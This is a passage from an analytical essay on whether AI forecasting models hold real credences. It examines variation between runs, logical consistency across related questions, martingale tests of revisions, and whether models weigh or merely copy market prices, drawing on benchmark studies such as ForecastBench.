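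Averaging also improved the ranking of events. AUC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, rose from 0.661 to 0.700 for Qwen3-32B, and it also rose for the other three models in the main comparison. This gain doesn't follow from algebra, as the variance identity does. It is modest evidence for the second view, which predicts that the runs share a signal partly hidden by random variation. But pooling the judgments of several independent people often improves ranking too, even though those people have no common credence.

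The spread might indicate how unsure the model is of its own probability. Dai and colleagues found that forecasts tended to have larger errors when the samples disagreed more, although the relationship weakened at high levels of disagreement. The models' stated confidence was a noisier guide. The link between disagreement and error is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasts near 50% have more room to vary than forecasts near 0% or 100%, and they also get worse Brier scores even when they are perfectly calibrated.

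Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation came from differences between lines of reasoning, which supports a mixture of the two views. That half looks like a fresh judgment each time, while the variation within a single line of reasoning looks more like noisy reporting. If the AIA Forecaster's variation also splits evenly, each part has a spread of about 5 points.

Offering the model tickets, as in the proposed test of extremization, would help here too. If the model declined to pay 40 cents for a dollar ticket on the new name in the run where it reached 28%, that estimate would be guiding its choice, regardless of the estimates from the other four runs. If it bought the ticket, the 28% was probably a poor report of a higher credence.

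## Do forecasts on related questions fit together?

A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 55% chance of no rain has made a mistake. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities must sum to 100%. Researchers can check a model's forecasts for this kind of mistake on the day it makes them, even for events that are decades away.

### How inconsistent forecasts lose money

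As with rain and no rain, the probabilities of any set of outcomes must add up to 100% if exactly one of them must happen, such as each candidate winning an election. Also, an event cannot be more likely than another event it guarantees. A candidate who wins by at least 5 points has also won by at least 1 point, so the larger margin cannot be more likely.

Someone who breaks these rules will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 55% chance of no rain, she should consider 60 cents and 55 cents fair prices for tickets that pay a dollar if right. Buying both costs her $1.15, and she gets back $1 whether or not it rains. If she thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points but a 40% chance of winning by at least 1, she will buy a ticket on the first outcome for 50 cents and sell one on the second for 40 cents. She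 loses $1.10 if the candidate wins by at least 1 point but less than 5, and 10 cents otherwise.

Her forecasts are also less accurate than they could be. If she had said 45% for both wins, her two squared errors would have added up to 0.605 instead of 0.61 after a 5-point win, 0.505 instead of 0.61 after a narrower one, and 0.405 instead of 0.41 otherwise. Moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowers the total squared error whatever the outcome.

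Credences are supposed to guide choices, but someone who acted on inconsistent forecasts would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Inconsistency is therefore evidence against treating all of a bot's forecasts as one agent's credences. It is weaker evidence against treating any single forecast as a credence, because a bot usually answers each question in a separate run and can't see its other answers. Similarly, if one person gives rain a 60% chance and another gives no rain a 55% chance, their forecasts conflict, but neither person is inconsistent.

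Some kinds of consistency also require no forecasting skill. A program that assigns 50% to every outcome will always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, although it will give three election candidates a total of 150%.

### Scoring inconsistency by the profit it allows

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned these bets into a score. They treated a model's forecasts as prices offered by an automated market maker and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

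V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total 10 points away from 100%, but they give a V of about 0.057, because the same gap raises V more when a forecast is near 0% or 100%.

Eight models were tested on ten such checks without web search. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed on more than half of the pairs of opposite questions, and about as often on pairs that were the same question in different words.

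More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between a forecaster's total inconsistency and its Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For inconsistency on pairs of opposite questions alone, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be somewhat more accurate. The study tested only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may do better on both measures. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with Brier scores, though less strongly (0.55 and 0.38).

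A more direct test is to make a forecaster consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the ones a trader would bet on. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. All of these models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

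### GPT-5.1 and its related questions

The GPT-5.1 test by Yuan and colleagues was much larger, covering 1,587 ForecastBench questions from mid-2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: the opposite event, a chain of events that each imply the next and, where possible, a full set of competing outcomes. A second check by a language model removed faulty groups, and the researchers read 150 of the approved groups and found no errors. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered every question separately. The searches took place after the fact with a date limit, so later information may have leaked into the results. A leak on one question but not its opposite would itself cause a contradiction.

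The sum of GPT-5.1's forecasts for a full set of competing outcomes was typically 47 points away from 100%, compared with 22 points for an event and its opposite. In the chains, the forecast for the narrower event exceeded the forecast for the broader one by an average of 1.9 points per step, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

Averaging ten runs cut the squared error on opposites by 76%. If the runs are independent, averaging ten removes nine tenths of the variance from random differences between runs, so those differences account for about 85% of the squared error in a single run.

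For competing outcomes, averaging ten runs reduced the error by only 21%, so by the same calculation noise explains about 24% of it. Even with unlimited runs, the forecasts' total would typically miss 100% by about 41 points.

The totals were mostly too high, since the error on competing outcomes fell by 20% when Yuan and colleagues multiplied all the forecasts by the same number below 1. Perhaps each run searches for reasons why its own outcome might happen and leaves too little probability for the others. The totals were furthest off on dataset questions, where they typically missed by 57 points, compared with 35 on market questions.

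The contradictions between opposites are mostly what we would expect if the models had fairly consistent credences but reported them with noise. Noise doesn't explain the totals for competing outcomes. Most of the error in those totals remains after averaging, so the forecasts don't come from a single set of probabilities.

### What made the reconciled forecasts better?

Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reconcile the forecasts. For each group of related questions, it took GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning as input and produced a new probability for each question. Training rewarded it about equally for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The three measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%, and the Brier score on the original questions improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375.

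They also tested simpler methods and versions of the reconciler with parts removed. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's single-run forecasts, and negative numbers mean improvement.

| Method | Brier score | Error on opposites | Error on competing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconciler | −9.3% | −89% | −90% |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | −85% | −87% |
| Reconciler given ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −57% |
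| Reconciler trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −67% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and the reasoning | −5.8% | −22% | −19% |

Without GPT-5.1's written reasoning, the reconciler still removed most of the inconsistency but lost about 70% of its gain in accuracy. Most of the useful information was therefore in what GPT-5.1 had written about each question, including the evidence it had found, rather than in the probabilities or the logical links between questions. The related questions seem to have added little accuracy, since the reconciler did almost as well when given ten runs of one question instead. The reward for consistency did not make the forecasts more accurate either. The differences between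 the full reconciler and the versions without related questions or without this reward could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows show the same split between consistency and accuracy within one model. GPT-5.1's new forecasts were perfectly consistent but less accurate when it saw the rules without the reasoning. They were more accurate but still quite inconsistent when it saw the reasoning without the list of rules.

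Changing each group's forecasts to the nearest consistent ones helped only a little, even though it always lowers the group's total squared error. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy on the original question in each group, and that forecast can get worse while the total improves. If a candidate's true chances are 40% of winning by at least 1 point and 30% of winning by at least 5 points, changing forecasts of 40% and 50% to 45% each makes the correct 40% forecast less accurate. Forecasters have to look at the evidence to know which forecast to change.

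At least two things could explain why the reasoning was so valuable. The reconciler may have gained by pooling evidence, since one run could have found an article that the others missed. Or training on outcomes may have taught the reconciler to judge the evidence in GPT-5.1's notes better than GPT-5.1 did. The second explanation would be worse for the idea that GPT-5.1's stated probability is its credence, because that probability would not reflect what the same run had just written. Yuan and colleagues could separate the two by giving the reconciler the reasoning from only one run. If most of the gain remained, pooling could not be the main cause.

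The average of ten runs also did better than the table suggests. Its Brier score was not significantly different from the full reconciler's (p = 0.21), although its forecasts were much less consistent.

### If one thing happens, how likely is another?

For conditional forecasts, the probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens. For example, a forecaster who gives a recession next year a 20% chance, and gives the stock market a 20% chance of a record high if there is a recession, should give the combination a 4% chance.

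The first version of ForecastBench tested this kind of judgment indirectly. For half of its questions, Karger and colleagues paired two events and asked models for the probability that both would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. A model that treated recessions and record highs as unrelated would get these probabilities wrong even if its separate forecasts for each event were good.

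The conditional rule was the best guide to accuracy of the ten checks Paleka and colleagues used. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. The conditional rule requires some view of how events are connected, whereas a forecaster could satisfy the rule for opposites by subtracting one probability from 100%.

According to Astral Codex Ten, when models did worse on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions, they seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers also said that asking a forecasting model to assume fast AI progress doesn't work, because the model raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what the assumption implies. This is a more serious failure than giving probabilities that add up to 110%, which random variation between runs could produce.

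A correct conditional forecast can sound wrong to someone thinking about causes. For example, a recession might get the opposition elected and then continue after the election. The chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins would be high, even if the opposition's policies did nothing to cause it. A model that mistakenly estimated the effect of an opposition win on the economy would get a bad score for misreading the question, regardless of how well it could forecast the economy.

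Making a model reason through conditional probabilities doesn't necessarily help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt, written by superforecasters, that used conditional odds. It was the only prompt tested that changed accuracy significantly, and it made the forecasts worse. Murphy similarly tested a version of BLF in which the model estimated how strongly each piece of evidence favored Yes or No, and BLF used Bayes' rule to update the forecast. This version was less accurate than one in which the model stated a new probability directly. These models' overall judgments were evidently better than the conditional judgments meant to support them.

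### Should anyone be able to predict a revision?

Forecasts of one event on different days also have to fit together. If you give an event 60% today and expect to give it 70% next week, you should already be at 70%. You can rationally expect to change your mind, but not in a particular direction on average. If tomorrow's news will move you from 60% to either 90% or 20%, you must think the move to 90% has about a 57% chance, so that the average is still 60%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

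He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models have this property as they reason. A second language model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. The researchers then fitted

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

M should be zero. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. M averaged 0.037 per step when models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions. At that rate, beliefs of 80% and 20% would move about 2 percentage points further apart with each step. Setups with M further from zero, in either direction, also tended to have worse Brier scores.

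The test used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and gave them no new evidence as they reasoned. A positive M might mean that their reasoning was biased toward their first opinion, or that they started with cautious language and became more definite.

Random error in the belief estimates biases this test too, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a predictable revision. With an error of 7 points and a spread of 30 points across questions, a perfectly rational reasoner would get an M of about −0.05. Entrenchment may therefore be greater than He and colleagues estimated.

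A live tournament could test how forecasters revise their probabilities over several days as real news arrives. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that revisions alone are enough to test whether successive forecasts of one event are calibrated. Metaculus's bot tournament gives bots only 90 minutes per question, but ForecastBench sometimes repeats a question in a later round. A researcher using those repeats would have to include questions that had already resolved, because a rational forecaster's revisions would seem predictable on the open questions alone. If an event could happen on any day before a deadline, its forecast probability should fall as days pass without it.

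BLF restates its forecast after each search, which allows another test. All five runs on the WorldAtlas question started at 50%. If an agent starts at 50% on every question about whether something will change by a deadline, and fewer than one in five of those changes happen, its forecasts will predictably fall on average. That would make the initial 50% a placeholder rather than the agent's actual estimate of the probability.

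### People contradict themselves too

Human forecasters also break these rules. When people judge several possible causes of an event separately, their probabilities often sum to more than 100%, as GPT-5.1's did for competing outcomes. Careful groups also disagree with each other. He and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers independently and the correlation between their decisions was only 0.58.

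The committees are a better comparison for separate runs of a model than one person is, because a person remembers her earlier answers. To treat people and models alike, a researcher would have to give each related question to a different forecaster. ForecastBench has no such comparison, because Karger and colleagues left the combined questions out of the human survey to save the expert forecasters' time for ordinary questions. It is therefore unclear whether a 47-point miss on competing outcomes is unusually bad.

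## Do models weigh a crowd forecast or copy it?

A forecaster's probabilities should be consistent with each other and take account of other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters saw a market price beside each market question, and Dominus quotes one of them as saying, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The tournament prompt gives models a price too. A model that answers 36% may have checked the price against everything else it knows and agreed with it, or it may have copied the number from the prompt, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

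### When should a forecaster defer?

Someone who knows nothing about a question except the market price should normally adopt the price. The philosopher Haim Gaifman made this idea precise by defining an expert, for a given person, as a source whose probabilities she would adopt on learning them:

P(event, given that the expert's probability is x) = x.

Many language models have good reason to give a market price substantial weight. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' forecasts on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold with the price on each model's training cutoff date, so the traders had no more recent news than the model. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

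A forecaster with evidence that the traders lack should move away from the price. Suppose the price is 36% and the forecaster finds a clue that is twice as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. The clue doubles the odds from 36 to 64 to 72 to 64, which is a probability of 53%. But if the traders had already seen the clue, the right answer is still 36%, because the price already reflects the clue and moving to 53% would count it twice.

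Another philosopher, Ned Hall, distinguishes experts who have more information than you from experts who are better at judging what information implies. If you have evidence that the second kind of expert lacks, you should adopt the probability she would reach if she had it too. In the example, that probability is 53%. A model can therefore have good reason to stay near the price even after reading all the news the traders read, because the traders may interpret it better.

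Sometimes a forecaster should depart from the market price even without private evidence, because traders make predictable mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices cannot resist such an overreaction. That is true of a system that only copies prices, but Good Judgment picked one case in which ignoring the market worked. A forecaster who did so routinely would probably lose accuracy.

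Matching the market price can therefore be reasonable. A model makes a mistake if it matches the price despite good evidence against it, or if it departs from the price without good reason. Most complaints about models concern copying, but the evidence suggests that the second mistake is more common.

### The AIA Forecaster with and without a price

Alur and colleagues tested how the market price and a search tool affect a system's forecasts on 76 past market questions from ForecastBench. They blocked the main prediction market sites, so the system received the price only when they supplied it.

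| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Model with price only | 0.103 |
| The price itself | 0.096 |
| Model with search only | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, seeing the market price made the model more accurate, but on average it would have done better still by repeating that price. The model changed the price even though it had no recent news and so had little reason to depart from the traders' estimate.

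With search, the model scored better than the price, and adding the price improved its score further. This rules out simple copying, since a model that copied the price would have scored 0.096. Adding the price helped almost as much with search (0.010) as without it (0.013), so the search results evidently didn't contain everything the traders knew.

It is less clear that the model was good at deciding when to trust the price, because a plain average of the price and the forecast the model made without it might have scored nearly as well. As with repeated runs, the average's Brier score is lower, and so better, than the mean of the two separate scores, here by a quarter of the average squared gap between the forecasts. The mean of the two scores, 0.085 and 0.096, is 0.0905. Alur and colleagues do not report the gap on these questions, but in their live test in August 2025 the system's forecasts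 typically differed from the prices of open markets by about 23 percentage points. With a gap that large, the plain average would score about 0.077, compared with the model's 0.075.

The questions were also few and already resolved. Leakage is a particular problem here, because a search result that reveals the outcome looks just like evidence the traders lacked. The live test avoids this problem, and the system did not see market prices during it. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the two.

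### The copier line

Entries in the ForecastBench tournament seem to rarely beat the market price. Dominus tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running so many tests, which keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%.

According to Dominus's own account of the scoring code, the benchmark scores the market on its price on the day forecasts are due, which is usually ten days newer than the price in the prompt. So Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as scoring worse than "the price they were handed".

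The newer price was more accurate on 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both, scoring 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older price. An entry that copied the supplied price would score about 0.008 worse than the newer one, and with enough questions the test would count it as significantly worse than the market. Some of the 442 entries may be in this position.

Dominus also calculates a fairer benchmark, the "copier line", which is the score an entry would get by submitting the supplied price unchanged. On the Brier Index, the line was 70.93 on August 11, 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below it. The other 69 scored above it, but some may have been lucky, and some may have looked up a newer price. Copying the price from the due date would have scored 72.26.

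Cassi AI's system (76.6) and the median superforecaster forecast (75.6) had the two strongest results. Each also beats the due-date price when tested alone (p = 0.004 for Cassi and p = 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus thinks it is fair to read them without the correction because others had singled out both before the analysis.

That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system for ranking high on mostly the same questions. About 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage and their results were independent, the luckiest entry would get a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. However, the due-date price is a harsh standard, and both leads would probably be about 0.008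 larger against the older price in the prompt.

The best evidence about the effect of supplying a price comes from the institute's own models, which it runs twice on identical questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 30 such pairs, and the run with the price scored better in 29. The median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

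But 68.1 is still below the copier line. It corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.102, compared with about 0.085 for the supplied price. Copying the price and then moving each forecast up or down at random by 13 points would give about the same score. Like the AIA Forecaster without search, these models had no news, and they made the same mistake.

### What resemblance to the price can show

GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of copying. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment repeats the 0.994 figure and complains that the institute's later claim of parity with superforecasters did not address the problem.

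The correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices leaves little room for independent judgment. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 35 points across questions, the part unrelated to price would have a standard deviation of only about 4 points. The small distances between the forecasts and the prices are better evidence of copying, because a forecaster who halved every price would have a correlation of exactly 1 but would hardly ever match a price.

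Copying the crowd forecast was sensible for GPT-4.5, which had no search tool and no news. Copying put the model at the top of the institute's ranking for market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer models. It also made progress harder to see. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best Brier score on market questions was improving by 0.015 a year when models saw market prices and by 0.036 a year when they did not.

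Supplying the probability in a test can also hide a model's biases. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios that called for a probability. Every model repeated the probability correctly when the scenario stated it, but when the models had to work it out, 14 were too optimistic and two were too pessimistic.

Dominus found that some of the top 30 entries on ForecastBench were closer to the market than a cautious forecaster would be likely to get by chance. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a point of a market price on 67% of questions, and blue-turtle on 58%. These rates overstate copying somewhat, because about half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%. If a hopeless candidate is priced at 1%, a forecaster who hasn't seen the price will often say 1% too.

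Dominus notes that these figures show resemblance to a price but not how the resemblance arose. An entry may have repeated the price in its prompt, looked up a newer one, or read a news article that quoted the odds. It may also have read the same news as the traders and reached the same conclusion, in which case it deserves full credit for its forecast.

The 2026 football World Cup shows how hard these explanations are to separate. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models search the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kickoff. Each model's probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds.

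Their explanations were much less alike. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the odds or the betting market in every forecast and GPT-5.5 did so in 92%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 12%, and otherwise wrote about attacking threat, defensive organization and recent form. Gemini may have read the odds without mentioning them, or anyone who knows the teams well may end up near the odds, since the odds also depend on how good the teams are. Ding and colleagues didn't test the models without access to odds, so we can't tell from their results which happened. We can't tell from the written explanations either, because they may not reflect how the models reached their numbers.

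The models' bets are more informative. Each model could bet up to $100 of virtual money per match. The bookmakers' margin averaged about 5%, so a bettor who agrees with the odds should expect to lose about 5 cents on every dollar and should not bet. Grok nevertheless bet on all 104 matches and Gemini on 103. GPT-5.5 bet on only 55, so the models could evidently decline.

Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence in its pick, but only 0.13 with the difference between its probability and the market's. Ding and colleagues compare this to the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, but that formula calls for no bet, however likely the team is to win, unless the bettor thinks the odds are too generous. Grok's probabilities were close to the market's, so by its own estimates it had little to gain from betting, but its stakes did not reflect this. It made a 10% profit, probably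 because favorites won more often in that tournament than the odds implied.

Claude made the opposite mistake, betting against the market's favorite 58% of the time and losing 24% of the money it staked on those bets. The loss could have been bad luck over a few dozen bets. But Claude mentioned the odds every time and still bet against the favorite that often, so it either found many mistakes in the odds or overrated its own judgment.

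### How much of the disagreement is worth keeping?

Once the outcomes are known, researchers can measure whether a model's disagreements with the market were useful. They mix the two forecasts and find the best weight. Write m for the market price and f for the model's forecast. The mixture is

m + w(f − m),

so w = 0 gives the price and w = 1 gives the model's forecast. If D is the average squared gap between f and m, the weight with the best Brier score is

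w = ½ + [B(market) − B(model)] / (2D),

where B is each forecaster's Brier score. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive an equivalent formula. It shows that a model can be worse than the market and still improve it. If they are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. The model's weight falls to zero only when its extra error is as large as D, which is what happens if its disagreements with the market are random noise.

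If a model has not seen the market price, a positive weight in the best mixture means that its forecasts add information to the price. On the 1,610 questions that Alur and colleagues took from liquid prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best mixture, with a weight of 0.33 on the model and 0.67 on the market, scored 0.106, better than either alone. The formula implies that the model and the market typically disagreed by about 21 points on these questions, so the model was not copying the market. The 95% interval for the model's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, but it may be too narrow because the questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates.

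Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern with weaker models. They tested four open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta, without search, on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best model scored 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after they were corrected for miscalibration. But combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved the score to 0.0732. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but the interval around it included zero.

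The models added more where fewer people were forecasting. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, their combined weight averaged 0.20, and in the quarter with the most it averaged 0.03. Traders in a busy market have probably already used most of the information a model has. These figures also suggest that a model's forecast should depart readily from a price set by a dozen people, but hardly at all from one set by thousands.

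For a model that has seen the price, the weight has a different meaning and directly tests whether the model weighs the price properly. A model that has combined the price with its own evidence correctly should have a weight of 1, because moving its forecast back toward the price would not improve it. A weight below 1 means that the model moved too far from the price, or often in the wrong direction. A weight above 1 means that it stayed too close to the price, which is what people have in mind when they complain about copying. For example, if the model's evidence supports moving from 36% to 53% and it moves only to 40%, the move should be about four times as large.

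Tiwari and colleagues also showed their four models the existing forecast. The models' accuracy score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979 (lower is better), and their typical distance from the existing forecast fell from about 13 points to 7. But their forecasts became less useful to someone who already had the existing one. The possible gain from mixing the models' forecasts with it fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, and the models' combined weight in the mix fell from 0.13 to 0.06.

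A weight of 0.06, far below 1, means that when these models moved 7 points from a forecast they had seen, less than half a point of the move was worth keeping. They had no recent news and mostly should have repeated the forecast. Seeing it also seems to have reduced what they could contribute, since combining the two forecasts would have worked better if the models had not seen the crowd's. Tiwari and colleagues say their results are consistent with imitation but do not prove that imitation caused the loss.

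An earlier study supports the same conclusion. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that the forecasts of models shown the median human forecast were less accurate than a simple average of the human and model forecasts. Averaging requires no judgment about which forecast to trust, and the models' own judgment about this seems to have produced less accurate forecasts.

Telling a model how to use the market price improves its forecasts, according to Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting Future Language*. They tested GPT-5.1 on 856 past Kalshi markets about whether a company would say a particular word, such as "tariff", on its next earnings call. The model read the transcript of the previous call and up to 100 news items. Its Brier score was 0.1991 without the price and 0.1674 with the price included as one more piece of information. Telling the model to start from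 the price and update it in light of the text improved the score to 0.1470, but the price alone scored better, at 0.1402.

GPT-5.1 therefore had plenty to read and was told how to use the price, but still did slightly worse than if it had copied the price. It did worst when it disagreed with confident traders. In 70 cases, the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50%. The market's forecast was better in 13 of the 14 cases where the price was above 70%, and in 13 of the 18 where it was below 50%. Kim and colleagues emphasize that the model did better when the price was between 50% and 70%, but its forecast beat the market's in only 22 of those 38 cases, which could easily be luck.

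A mixture of 70% market price and 30% model forecast scored 0.1392, which was 0.001 better than the price alone. Kim and colleagues do not test whether this difference is more than chance, and one of them works for Kalshi. The published scores imply that the best weight on the model was about 0.27, so the best mixture would move roughly a quarter of the way from the price to the model's forecast.

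| Forecaster | Had it seen the price? | Best weight on its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster on liquid markets | No | 0.33 |
| Four open models without search (Tiwari and colleagues) | No | 0.13 |
| The same four models | Yes | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 on earnings calls (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | About 0.27 |
| AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench market questions | Probably | 0.87 |

The last row is the only one in which a model given the price may have used it well. Alur and colleagues fitted the same kind of mixture to the 76 ForecastBench questions and gave the AIA Forecaster a weight of 0.87 (interval 0.42 to 1). They conclude that the market price adds nothing to their system's forecasts. But the forecasts in that comparison scored 0.075, the same as the version that already had the price in its prompt. If they are the same forecasts, the price added nothing because the system had already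 used it. However, the complete system, with its supervisor and final correction, might also have reached 0.075 without the price. Their method does not allow weights above 1, so it could not have detected a model that stayed too close to the price.

The AIA Forecaster could search for news and the four open models could not, which is probably the main reason for the difference between 0.87 and 0.06. GPT-5.1 also had news, so news alone is not enough. Averaging ten runs probably helped the AIA Forecaster too, because it reduces random variation, which looks like unjustified disagreement with the market. The questions also differed, and 76 is a small sample. A researcher could check the effect of averaging by fitting w to single runs and to averages of ten runs of the same model, all with the price in the prompt.

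### Showing a model the wrong price

Researchers can fit weights only after questions resolve. They could learn more, and sooner, by varying the price they show the model. If the real price is 36%, they could show 36% in some runs, 22% in others (half the odds) and 53% in the rest (double the odds), with the same news and no search tool in every run.

Anchoring would make a simple version of this test hard to interpret. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews studies in which numbers shifted models' estimates without being directly informative about the answer. A model might therefore move toward a price simply because there is a number in the prompt. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this by giving models the same number but describing it either as the output of a random generator or as coming from a reliable source. A model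 that treats a price as evidence should move toward the number when the source is described as reliable and ignore it when it is described as random.

Even this would not separate weighing from copying. If the false price doubles the odds, the forecast odds double for a model that copies the price. They also double for a model that gives the price full weight and then adjusts it for its own evidence, because the adjustment multiplies whatever odds it starts from. With the clue from the earlier example, that model would forecast 53% when shown a price of 36%, and 69% when shown 53%. The two models differ only in how they respond to the clue.

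The experiment therefore has to vary the news as well. Researchers could give the model news that doubles the odds and change only its date, making it either a week older than the price or a day newer. If it is older, the traders have probably already taken it into account. The table shows what different models would answer when the price is 36%.

| How the model uses the price | Clue older than the price | Clue newer than the price | Price from a random generator |
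|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it | 36% | 53% | Its own estimate |
| Copies it | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Counts the clue twice | 53% | 53% | Its own estimate |
| Ignores it | Its own estimate | Its own estimate | Its own estimate |

The strength of real news is rarely known, so researchers would first have to measure how far the clue moves the model's forecast when the model sees no price. They would also need repeated runs. If runs on the same information typically differ by 7 points, the average of ten runs with the old clue and the average of ten with the new one would differ by about 3 points by chance. Averaging over 100 questions would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.3 points, so researchers could detect even a small effect of the date without waiting for the questions to resolve.

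A model might also suspect that the price is false. If all the news points to a Yes and the price is 22%, a careful forecaster should wonder whether the price is a mistake. Researchers should therefore keep the changes modest and check the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, though the suspicion may not appear there.

ForecastBench already provides a natural version of the test with stale prices. Researchers could select questions where the market price moved a lot in the ten days before forecasts were due, say from 36% to 53%. A model that stayed at 36% despite being able to search would have copied the old price or missed the news. One that moved to 53% might have weighed the news or found the new price. To tell which, researchers would have to block the market sites, as Alur and colleagues did, and remove articles that quote the odds.

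A model can copy a price and still have a credence, as long as the number affects its other judgments. Someone who takes an umbrella after hearing that there is a 70% chance of rain has a credence of 70%, even though the number came from a meteorologist. Researchers could test a model by showing it a false price on one question and then asking a related question for which it has no price. For example, if the model is shown a high price on Anthropic keeping its supply chain label, it should lower its forecast that the Pentagon will sign a new contract with the company by June. If the false price changes only the model's answer to the first question, the model has repeated a number without believing it in any useful sense.

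## Does a bot's probability belong to the model or to the system around it?

GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, is a Python program that calls several language models, search services and a web browser, and combines the results. If its forecasts express credences, it isn't obvious whether those credences belong to the program, to one of the models or to a single run.

### Inside a winning bot

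Suppose GreeneiBot2 receives the question about Anthropic's supply chain label. According to its maker's description, as relayed by Metaculus, the program starts several research jobs at once. AskNews supplies news and a longer research report. Two models from the search company Perplexity and a version of GPT-5 with web search do their own research. GPT-5 or a browsing tool processes screenshots of the linked pages.

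Before any model produces a forecast, language models have already made judgments that will affect it. If one of the reports includes the conclusion that a court will probably leave the label in place, the forecasting model receives that opinion along with the evidence.

The program then sends the research to language models and asks for a probability. Suppose three runs return 55%, 62% and 71%. A model wrote each of these numbers after reading the evidence, so they are the best candidates for a model's credences. The program then combines them, perhaps by taking the median, 62%, which only one run gave, or the mean, 63%, which no run gave.

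Software contributes more to the forecast on numeric questions. GreeneiBot2, for example, builds a full probability curve from percentiles and spikes. The score depends on the height of that curve at the true value, and the model may never have given a probability for that value.

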